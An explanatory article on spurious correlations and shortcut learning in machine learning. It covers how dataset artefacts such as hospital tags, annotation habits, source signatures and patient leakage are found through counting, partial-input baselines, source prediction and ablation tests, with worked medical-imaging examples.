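# Detecting and removing spurious correlations in training data and testing models on external data

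## What is a spurious correlation, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Hans performed across Germany, answering sums by tapping his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans could not do arithmetic but was watching his questioner, whose posture and face relaxed at the correct tap. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

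Machine-learning researchers named a fault in their own systems after the horse Clever Hans. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, can reach the right answer through a cue that nobody meant it to use. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses in photographs with state-of-the-art accuracy, mostly by relying on a source tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures.

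A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. An *artefact* is the feature in that link, introduced by the way people collected, labelled or processed the data. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on an artefact. In the photographs, the link between the source tag and the label "horse" was the spurious correlation, the tag was the artefact, and the rule "if the tag is present, predict horse" was the shortcut.

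### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Suppose a hospital assembles 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with some disease and 500 from healthy people. Technicians on the ward with most of the sick patients put a small tag in the corner of each image, so the tag appears on 475 of the diseased X-rays and 25 of the healthy ones. Zech and colleagues reported a similar metal token in a 2018 pneumonia study. Suppose also that a model ignores the lungs and answers "diseased" whenever it finds a tag.

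| Group | Images | Correct answers of the tag-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tag | 475 | 475 |
| Diseased, no tag | 25 | 0 |
| Healthy, tag | 25 | 0 |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | 475 |

It classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, or 95%, but its accuracy is 0% on the 50 images where tag and disease disagree. At a hospital where tags are equally common among sick and healthy patients, its accuracy on an even mix of the two drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

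Each row of the table is a *group* of examples that share one label and one state of the artefact. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, here 0%. Medical papers often report *AUC* instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this case, AUC on the original images reveals the problem no better than accuracy does. If ties count as half, the tag-only model has an AUC of 0.95 on those images and 0.5 at the hospital with evenly spread tags.

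### Why a random split inherits the artefact

Developers normally shuffle their data, train on most of it and score the model on the rest. This is an *internal test*, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. A random sample of 200 of the 1,000 X-rays contains, on average, 95 tagged diseased images, 95 untagged healthy ones and 10 where the tag and the disease status disagree. The tag-only model therefore scores about 95% again. This happens even when the split is done correctly, because random sampling tends to preserve the correlation between tag and disease.

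An internal test catches overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training examples and fails on any others. A shortcut passes the test because it also works on new images from the same wards. An *external test* uses data from a source that played no part in building the model, such as another hospital. It can expose the shortcut, provided the other hospital uses its tags differently.

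*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes changed position. At least three rules fit the original data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images from the same source would not rule out any of these rules, however many images were used. Telling them apart requires *out-of-distribution* data, which differ from the training data in some systematic way (the difference is called a *distribution shift*). For instance, if the sizes of the objects are randomised, counting white pixels no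 longer works.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help much either. Geirhos and colleagues observed that even large, varied datasets contain many shortcut opportunities. In the X-ray case, a million images from the same wards would have the same uneven distribution of the tag.

One could score the four groups separately in the internal test, but only if someone had noticed the tag and recorded it for every image. Even then, a draw of 200 would contain only about five untagged diseased patients, too few to estimate performance in that group reliably.

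### Why training settles on the easy feature

Part of the explanation is plain arithmetic. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) contrast the average loss, which standard training minimises, with the worst-group loss, which it never consults. (A loss is a numerical penalty for wrong answers.) If p(g) is the share of group g in the data and L(g) its mean loss, the two are:

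L_avg = Σ p(g) · L(g)

L_wg = max L(g)

If the loss is the error rate, the tag-only model has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1, the highest possible. The two groups it misclassifies each make up only 2.5% of the data, so they have little effect on the average.

Anyone choosing by average error would pick the tag-reader over a model that reads the lungs and is right 80% of the time in every group. Combining the two cues would not solve the problem. A tag multiplies the odds of disease by 19 (95 to 5), while a healthy-looking lung divides them by only 4 (80 to 20), so if the cues err independently, the odds still favour the tag by nearly 5 to 1 when they conflict. The most accurate yes-or-no rule on these data is therefore to follow the tag, and a good optimiser would learn this shortcut. The lung evidence would change the prediction only if it were more than 95% reliable.

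Real networks also rely on an easy feature over a harder one even when the harder one is just as reliable, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built synthetic data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient on its own to predict the label. Scrambling all 249 complex features in the test data left the AUC at 1.0, while scrambling only the simple one reduced it to 0.5. In related experiments, networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the original networks could have learned the complex features.

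Which features are easy to learn depends on the network as well as the data. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises earlier work by Hermann and colleagues, who found that a network's reliance on a feature depends jointly on how reliably the feature indicates the label and how readily the network can extract it from the input. A tag of fixed shape in a fixed corner is both reliable and easy to extract, which is probably not true of faint shadows in lung tissue.

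There are competing explanations of the mechanism. In "gradient starvation", the network soon fits most examples using the easy feature, so their loss shrinks, and so does the signal that would have trained it on harder features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) applies this explanation to images, where learning coarse patterns leaves too little signal for learning fine texture. It also cites evidence that optimisers that don't use gradients favour simple solutions too, so gradient starvation can't be the full explanation. The rival "volume hypothesis" holds that simple solutions occupy a vastly larger part of the space of possible networks, so almost any search will find one.

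What happens later in training is less clear. Once the tag-only rule fits 950 of the X-rays, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the 50 exceptions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes that this remaining loss can make a sufficiently capable model switch to the real evidence. But with so few exceptions, a large network can instead memorise them and keep the shortcut for everything else, a possibility Steinmann and colleagues (2024) raise in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

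Theory gives some reason for optimism about the usual training procedure. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that shortcuts have an early advantage, but the noise from training on small random batches eventually favours the correct features, whereas training on the full dataset favours shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier listed small-batch training among the things that push networks towards simple functions. Since small batches are standard practice and shortcuts still turn up, the theorem is probably best read as describing a tendency under its assumptions.

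More training data can make a model either less or more reliant on spurious cues. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the errors it leaves. On this view, a learner abandons a simple shortcut for a complex feature only when there are enough examples for the better fit to outweigh the extra complexity. With still more data, the learner may adopt a complex cue that is itself unreliable, which it would not have done with a smaller dataset. The networks they trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the predicted sequence.

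### In the data, in the model, in the decision

People often confuse three claims about artefacts. The first is that the correlation exists in the data, which anyone can check by counting from a list of tags and diagnoses. The second is that the model *encodes* the feature, meaning that someone could recover it from the model's internal activations. The third, which is usually the one that matters, is that the model *uses* the feature, so its answers would change if the feature did.

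A model may not use a correlation that is present in its training data. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a deep neural network on the same photographs as their tag-reading classifier, and it also had an excellent test score. A heatmap showed that the pixels that contributed most to its output were on the horse and rider. Both models could have used the tag, and their test scores did not show which one relied on it.

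The difference between encoding an attribute and using it has caused more trouble, particularly with patients' age, sex and race. In a typical experiment, reported in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), researchers froze a trained model and fitted a linear classifier to the activations of its next-to-last layer to predict demographic attributes. The classifier succeeded, although nobody had given the model those attributes as labels. The researchers suggested that this encoding could explain why the model underdiagnosed some groups of patients. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang and colleagues (2023) found similar encoding in disease classifiers across several kinds of medical image, but warned that a model need not use what it encodes.

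A newer paper, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), supports the warning, although it examined privacy leakage rather than wrong diagnoses. The researchers tested three image encoders on chest X-rays. On one large dataset, they could recover sex from the strongest encoder with an AUC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78. But how strongly an encoder represented a patient's demographics did not predict how vulnerable that patient was to leakage. All 72 associations tested on that dataset were equivalent to zero. The results were less consistent on a second dataset, where only 22 of 28 associations met the study's criterion on correlation. The study shows that a high encoding score implies little by itself, but it doesn't show whether a diagnostic model relies on age or sex.

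A model can also represent the right evidence without using it. For example, a model that ignores the lungs in its answers may still represent them quite well. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work in which networks that had learned spurious correlations still contained the intended features, and researchers could recover those features by retraining only the final layer.

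*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) studied systems that flag unusual examples without any labels, and found that they were right for the wrong reasons in many different ways. The main cause was the models' structure rather than their data, because the structure left them unable to detect the relevant features however much data they had.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, that is, when it arises by chance or because some third thing drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely mean this. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers and found that 12 of them, or 4%, relied on a causal definition. The others, where they gave a reason at all, appealed to one or more of four ideas:

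- The correlation does not generalise to new data (126 papers).
- It is not relevant to the task (104).
- It is socially or ethically harmful (80).
- A human would not use it (53).

The hospital tag is spurious by every criterion, so it is an easy example. Other correlations are spurious by some criteria but not others. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and would work decently for prediction. In CelebA, a popular dataset of celebrity faces, 95% of the blond people are women. Researchers treat that correlation as spurious because it involves gender, although a hair-colour classifier that uses it is unlikely to do much harm.

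Each of the four ideas is also indefinite until something more is specified. No model generalises to every dataset, so the generalisation view means nothing until someone says which data the model will be used on, and Bell and Wang found that authors rarely do. It is odd to require likeness to humans from systems that people build to outperform doctors. Defining a spurious correlation by the conditions of use takes the generalisation view and requires the developer to name those conditions.

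The two surveys that try to unify the field also disagree about the definition. Ye and colleagues require that the spurious attribute be non-predictive of the label and occur in more than one class, which suits methods that compare groups. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. They call a correlation spurious when it ties the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, whatever the correlation's strength. Worst-group accuracy can miss a perfect correlation. If all 500 diseased patients have the tag and no healthy patients do, two of the four groups are empty, and a model that relies on the tag scores 100% on the two that remain. Steinmann and colleagues also separate *sampling-induced* correlations, created by data collection, from *world-induced* ones, such as waterbirds appearing mostly against water. The water is spurious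 if the task is to identify the bird, but if the task is to identify the habitat, the bird is the spurious feature.

Both surveys exist because researchers had studied the same problem under different names, including shortcut learning, group robustness, simplicity bias and Clever Hans behaviour. Steinmann and colleagues divide the methods into detection (using model performance, input perturbations, explanations of the model's output, or causal analysis) and mitigation (in the dataset, in the model, or during use). Ye and colleagues group theirs by stage: changes to the data, changes to what the model learns to represent, and repairs after training, plus a class for special settings. Researchers still use different names, which *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets out to reconcile.

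Age is harder to judge than a tag. Suppose the diseased patients in a dataset are on average much older than the healthy ones. If the disease becomes more common with age, a model that uses age is relying on legitimate evidence, as a physician would. But the same age difference can result from how the data were collected. If the hospital sends its younger patients to a clinic across town, a model that relies on the difference will miss the disease in young people elsewhere. Both explanations may be true at once. Even when the link is genuine, a model that relies heavily on age may underdiagnose the young, which some would call harmful and others would call an accurate use of base rates.

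Forcing a model to be invariant to age or sex does not resolve this. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) concludes that such invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, because models may need to encode demographic attributes to do their task, and a model with an invariant internal representation can still use those attributes in its predictions. The paper recommends measuring how well the model predicts for different groups of patients.

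## How can artefacts be found in a dataset before training?

The best time to find an artefact is before training. Developers can count how often each feature occurs with each label, try to predict the label from a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to determine it, try to predict where each example came from, and look for overlap between the training and test sets. Some of these audits involve training a small throwaway classifier, but none requires the finished model.

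### Counting features against labels

The simplest audit is a two-by-two table. For the tagged X-rays it looks like this:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 475 | 25 |
| No tag | 25 | 475 |

The odds of disease are 19 to 1 with a tag and 1 to 19 without one. The *odds ratio* is the first divided by the second, or 361. If the tag and the disease were unrelated, the odds ratio would be about 1 and each cell would hold about 250 images. A chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones. The result for this table is 810, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

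The problem with 361 is obvious without a test, but tests become useful when there are thousands of candidate features, such as scanner settings, image sizes or every word in a vocabulary. At a 5% threshold, testing 1,000 harmless features would produce about 50 false alarms. To reduce these, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 features would be flagged only if its p-value were below 0.005%.

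Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, screened 28,000 words this way in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels. For each word and label they computed

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share one would expect from an uninformative word, which is 1/3 here. At a significance level of 1% with the Bonferroni correction, z has to exceed about 5. A very large number of words passed, including ones as bland as "for" and "to".

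The reason is that, for a given skew, z grows with n, the number of times the word occurs. Suppose 36% of a word's occurrences carry some label, instead of the expected 33.3%. If the word occurs 100 times, z is 0.6. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is 5.7 and the word passes the corrected threshold, although the skew is the same and raises the odds of the label by only an eighth.

Small skews are also hard to avoid. Gardner and colleagues model the people who build a dataset as sometimes discarding examples that contradict their expectations. Suppose film reviews containing "amazing" would otherwise be evenly split between positive and negative, but the builders discard the negative ones with probability r. The positive share of reviews containing the word then approaches 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.1 that is 52.6%, and collecting more reviews does not remove the skew.

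A big dataset will have a long list of significant features, and the size of the odds ratio is probably a better guide to which to check first. Ranking by odds ratio alone is unreliable, because a word that occurs only once always correlates perfectly with its label. It makes sense to use the significance test to discard flukes and the odds ratio to sort the remaining features.

Which of these associations are spurious depends on the model's purpose. Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious because they want to measure whether a machine understands language, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by the word "amazing" alone. But if a company only wants to sort film reviews, the same correlation may hold in the reviews it sorts.

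### Predicting the label from too little of the input

A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier that sees only part of the input, chosen so that this part alone should not determine the answer. If the classifier beats chance, that part contains clues to the label. Unlike counting, this method has the advantage that nobody has to specify the clue in advance.

The classic example comes from natural language inference, the task the SNLI dataset was built for. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses, and it classified 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most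 common label. On MultiNLI, a later and more varied dataset, the classifier scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

The clues came from the way people had written the data. Online workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis that contradicted it, one that was certainly true and one that was merely possible. They often contradicted the premise by adding a negation or changing a dog to a cat. They wrote certainly true hypotheses by replacing "dog" with "animal", and merely possible ones by adding a purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose worked example used "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

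*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of artefact in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' data than on the human-written SNLI, which suggests that language models share some artefacts that differ from those of crowdworkers.

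Researchers now use these baselines mostly on questions about images. On the medical image questions in *MedQA-MM* (2026), 13 open-model configurations averaged 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, passed this check because text-only accuracy fell to the 25% expected from guessing.

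The 54% cannot all be attributed to artefacts, because a model trained on a lot of medical text can make a decent guess from a patient's symptoms, as a doctor could. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates such knowledge-based shortcuts from statistical ones. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without the picture because it has learned how tall refrigerators usually are. A statistical shortcut relies instead on a pattern in the benchmark, such as "2" being the answer to over half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of visual understanding. A small classifier trained only on the dataset's own text has little outside knowledge to draw on, so a high score from it is better evidence of an artefact than a high score from a large language model.

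Multiple-choice questions raise a similar difficulty, because a good test-taker can sometimes work out the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) has language models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It flags an item only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. If the guessed question does match, the model has more or less answered the question as intended.

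A partial-input baseline that scores at chance level does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts. As *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes, its score gives only a lower bound on the information available. A stronger classifier might find a clue that a weak one missed.

### Predicting where the data came from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros pooled images from 12 well-known collections and trained a classifier to name the collection each image came from. It scored well above chance, which ought to be difficult if every collection were a fair sample of the visual world. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with three much larger and more varied web collections. The network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with machine-learning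 backgrounds, who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

As a control, Liu and He also drew three fake datasets at random from a single collection and trained the network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small training sets, but it scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level. A high score on held-out images therefore indicates a real difference between the sources.

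Researchers disagree about what the difference consists of. When Liu and He blurred the images or added noise, accuracy mostly stayed above 75%, and they concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute this conclusion in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The collections differ in their original image sizes, and shrinking every image to a common size leaves traces that depend on the original size. They gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square. The classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to the collection in which images of that size are most common.

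Their further claim, that the collections hardly differ in content, seems less well supported. It rests on a clustering method that matched images to collections only 47% of the time, but a simple linear classifier using the same features reached 67%. This dispute matters less than it might seem when looking for artefacts, because a model can use a resizing trace as a shortcut just as well as a difference in content, and a person is much less likely to notice the trace.

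Medical images are at least as easy to trace to their source. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a network identified almost perfectly which of four public archives an X-ray came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans from six centres to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 points, far too coarse to show most anatomy. A simple classifier applied directly to those points scored 0.95 for predicting the centre but only 0.33 for the patient's sex, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different centres scan different people, but adjusting a network's features for age, sex and diagnosis preserved at least 95% of its score for predicting the centre. Unrecorded differences, such as how much patients moved in the scanner, could still explain part of that score.

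Given results like these, it's safest to assume that a model can identify the hospital. The harm depends on whether the hospital helps to predict the label. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 500 X-rays. If half of each hospital's X-rays are labelled diseased, predicting from the hospital alone is no better than chance. If 400 of A's and 100 of B's are labelled diseased, a model can be right 80% of the time using only the hospital. An audit therefore needs both the source classifier and a table of source against label, which here gives an odds ratio of 16.

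In a pooled dataset, every image from one source may have the same label, so a model can predict the label from the source. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with a Canadian breast-screening dataset in which only 1.29% of cases were suspicious. To get more positive cases, they added abnormal mammograms from two public collections, while every normal mammogram still came from the Canadian programme. A classifier could identify the source with an AUC of 0.9998. On the Canadian test images, the AUC for detecting abnormalities fell from 0.737 to 0.620 after they added both collections.

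Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues attribute the fall to the model detecting the source instead of the disease. That is plausible, but the added cases also differed medically, since they were mostly obvious abnormalities and not the subtle ones typical of screening. The explanation also fits badly with their test on a mixture in which some abnormal images came from the added collections and all the normal ones were Canadian. A model that had learned to call foreign images abnormal should have done extremely well there, but the AUC was only about 0.65. The shortcut was certainly available, but it is much less clear that the model used it.

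### Duplicates and repeated patients

*Leakage* means that information from the test set has reached the training process. In medical data, this usually happens because images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. One person may contribute dozens of images, and if a developer splits them at random, the model can learn to recognise a particular skull and associate it with a diagnosis. The patient's identity then works as an artefact, and the shortcut does not help the model diagnose new patients.

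If a dataset has several images per patient, splitting it randomly by image will almost certainly put images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. With only three images per patient and 20% of images held out, about 96% of test images come from patients who also have images in the training set.

Putting slices of one person's brain scan in both the training and test sets can greatly inflate accuracy. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues on a single set of brain scans. Accuracy was 94% when they split the scans slice by slice, but 66% when they kept all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set. Only 2 of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for a credible result.

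*Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* distinguishes several forms of leakage that need different checks. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, finds exact copies. Resized or recompressed copies have different hashes, so finding them requires a measure of visual similarity. Neither method can detect different images of the same patient. That requires patient identifiers, which public datasets often leave out.

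Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*. They hashed 2,000 public brain images of five rare diseases and found 12 duplicates, some of them split between the dataset's original training and test folders. After they removed the duplicates and made a new random split, their classifier labelled all 200 test images correctly. But the dataset had no patient identifiers, so nobody can tell how many of those images showed a brain that also appeared in the training images. Bachir and colleagues rightly don't treat the result as evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

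Where identifiers exist, the problem is easy to solve by keeping all of a patient's data on one side of the split. Researchers often don't do this, or don't report it. *MalariaNet* describes a popular set of 27,558 blood-cell images from about 200 patient slides, which is usually split by cell even though every filename includes the slide's identifier. In a review of dental X-ray studies, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, only 4 of 16 publications reported splitting by patient.

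### A case from network traffic

The same problems occur outside medicine. Network operators use classifiers to identify which app or malicious program produced a stream of packets. Encryption hides the packets' contents, so the classifiers rely on what remains visible, such as addresses, timings and other header fields. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, screened these fields in 19 public datasets before training any classifier.

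Header fields can take thousands of values, which makes a two-by-two table awkward. Wang and colleagues used *mutual information* instead:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The mutual information between a field X and the label Y is zero when they are independent, and grows as the field becomes more predictive of the label. A field with a nearly unique value for every packet gets a high score by chance, so the score expected under random shuffling was subtracted and the result rescaled to a maximum of 1.

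Internet addresses and port numbers consistently ranked near the top. Dataset builders often use these fields to assign the labels, so a classifier that uses them is partly reproducing the labelling rule. Other suspicious fields included timestamps and sequence numbers, whose absolute values can identify a particular recording session.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the distributions of some fields changed with the network. They compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The "window size", the amount of data a device can currently receive, had a divergence of 2.36 between the two connections, compared with 0.06 for packet length. This comparison tests almost directly whether a correlation will hold in use, but it requires data from a second environment.

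They then blanked out the suspicious fields and measured the effect on two classifiers. Blanking addresses and ports lowered accuracy on all six datasets, in one case from 39% to 29%. They claim that blanking the server name also lowered accuracy, but in their figures it raised the neural network's accuracy on three of the six. These scores come from held-out traffic in the same datasets, so they don't show whether blanking the fields improves accuracy on another network.

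### Where audits of the data fall short

Ranking single fields by how much information they share with the label can miss a shortcut, because two features can be uninformative separately but determine the label together. Wang and colleagues argue that such a ranking should catch any field a model uses as a shortcut, since the field must share some information with the label. But suppose hospital A puts its tag on the left for sick patients and on the right for healthy ones, while hospital B does the reverse. If the numbers are balanced, the side of the tag and the hospital each have an odds ratio of 1, yet a model that uses both gets every diagnosis right. Testing pairs of features would expose this, but a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs.

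Counting also works only for features that someone has thought of and recorded. Partial-input baselines and source prediction partly get around this, but someone still has to decide which part of the input shouldn't matter, or know which hospital each image came from. When these methods succeed, they show that a clue exists but not what it is. Liu and He admitted that the form of the bias their network had found remained largely unclear, and the resizing explanation came two years later.

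Finally, an audit of the data doesn't establish that a model will use the artefacts it finds. Gardner and colleagues tried to check this by giving trained language models single words as input. For each SNLI label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics with the 50 lowest. The average probability the model gave to the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z-statistics, so the model had learned at least some of the skew. On a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2 points. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

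## Does the model still succeed when the real evidence is taken away?

One way to check whether a trained model relies on an artefact is to remove the evidence it is supposed to need, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray, and test whether it is still right. This is a form of *dataset ablation*, which means removing part of every input, or some of the examples, and measuring what the model can still do.

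### Three kinds of removal

The easiest version of this check changes only the test images. Suppose someone blacks out the lungs in the tagged X-rays from the earlier example. The tag-only model would still get 95% right, so it doesn't need the lungs. A model that used only the lungs would drop to about 50%.

A developer can also black out the lungs in the training images and train a new model from scratch. The new model would learn the tag and score about 95%. This would show that the rest of the image is enough to predict the label in this dataset, but not whether the original model used the tag. The classifiers that judged sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone tested datasets this way.

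The third option is to leave the images intact and remove some of the examples. Dropping 450 of the tagged diseased X-rays and 450 of the untagged healthy ones leaves 25 in each group, so the tag no longer predicts disease. The developer then retrains the model and tests it on images where the tag is evenly spread. If the new model does worse than hoped, this may be because it had only a tenth of the data. For a fair comparison, the developer also needs to train a model on 100 X-rays drawn at random, which would keep the original skew.

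| What the developer removes | If performance holds up | If performance falls |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence, at test time only | This model can do without the evidence | Either the model relied on the evidence or the altered images confused it |
| The evidence, before retraining | The rest of the input predicts the label, but the original model may not have used it | This kind of model found no usable clue in the rest |
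| Suspect examples, before retraining (tested where the artefact is balanced) | The model didn't need those examples; if it improves, they probably taught a shortcut | The examples taught something useful, or too few remain |

Removing examples by group requires a record of which examples contain the artefact. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. A model can therefore learn to detect the tube and will then miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studied this problem by choosing training images so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not, an odds ratio of 9. It tested on equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. In one of its two datasets, only some images had drain labels, so the study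 trained a classifier to find drains in the rest and discarded every image for which the classifier's prediction was uncertain.

Leaving out a whole source is easier, because developers usually know where each image came from. *Joint Shape Representation and Classification for Detecting PDAC* (2018), on the most common type of pancreatic cancer, excluded a public archive from the US National Institutes of Health because a model might classify scans by their resolution alone. It used only scans from one machine.

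### Why retraining matters

A model may fail on images with a hole in them because it has lost its evidence, or only because it has never seen a hole before. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much the second problem matters. They took a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs degraded in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost.

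Removing features without retraining the model can make useless features look important. In a small synthetic experiment, Hooker and colleagues built data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, and removed the 12 unrelated ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, but when they did, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

Retraining means that the developer is now testing a different model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result therefore reflects the features of the dataset more than any particular model. Retraining can also miss redundant cues. If a hospital puts tags in two corners, removing one doesn't lower performance, because a retrained model can use the other. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more and more of the input and looking for a sudden drop in performance.

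If a model still answers correctly after the real evidence is removed from the images at test time, it is probably using a clue in what remains, and this should worry its developer. Failure is less informative than success because the model may have failed only because the altered images were unfamiliar, whereas unfamiliarity usually doesn't explain correct answers.

### Pancreatic cancer without the pancreas

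*Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration of these tests on CT scans, which consist of many cross-sectional slices. It used 82 scans of healthy pancreases from one public archive and 82 scans of pancreatic tumours from another. The healthy scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and the tumour scans from General Electric ones. Scanning began about 70 seconds after contrast dye was injected for the healthy scans and 80 to 85 seconds after for the tumour scans. The healthy scans averaged 256 slices and the tumour scans 95. A model could therefore get every label right by recognising which archive a scan came from.

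*Fully Automatic Deep Learning Framework for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Detection* (2021) also used the same two archives, combining them into a test set with every cancer from one and every healthy pancreas from the other. The developers had trained their system on different scans, so at least it could not have learned to tell the archives apart.

Mahmood and colleagues prepared every scan in four formats:

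- The whole scan.
- The scan with the pancreas removed, by setting its pixels to zero. They removed the entire organ and not just the tumour.
- The pancreas only, cropped and enlarged.
- A noise image. They subtracted each slice from the next, which cancels most of the anatomy, discarded patches that still contained an edge, and averaged the rest. What remains is mostly grain from the scanner and its software.

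They trained one system on each format and tested all four systems on every format. Each system passed the slices through a fixed network, pre-trained on everyday photographs, and learned only a small classifier on top. When the training and test formats matched, the results were:

| Training and test format | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 | 0.73–0.92 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 | 0.89–1.00 |
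| Pancreas removed | 0.97 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Noise image | 0.98 | 0.96–1.00 |

The pancreas-only format gave the worst result. If the systems had been detecting tumours, it should have given the best, and the formats without a pancreas should have given about 0.5. The results for the other three formats are too close to rank with so few scans (each round of testing used about 17).

The system trained on whole scans did very well on scans with the pancreas removed, and the system trained on scans without the pancreas did very well on whole scans. Both did significantly worse on the pancreas-only and noise formats.

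The strongest evidence is that the whole-scan system still succeeded when the pancreas was removed from the images, because this tests the same model without the organ. Its poor performance on the pancreas-only images is weaker evidence, because an enlarged crop of one organ looks very different from a whole abdomen. The noise result shows that scanner noise alone can separate the two archives, but not that the whole-scan system used it. That system did badly on noise images, so it may have relied on something else, such as the spread of the contrast dye. Mahmood and colleagues could not identify the cause, partly because the archives omitted many of the scanner settings.

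Even the 0.82 isn't a reliable estimate of how well a system can detect tumours from the pancreas, because the pixels inside the organ came from the same two sets of scanners and probably contain some of the same grain.

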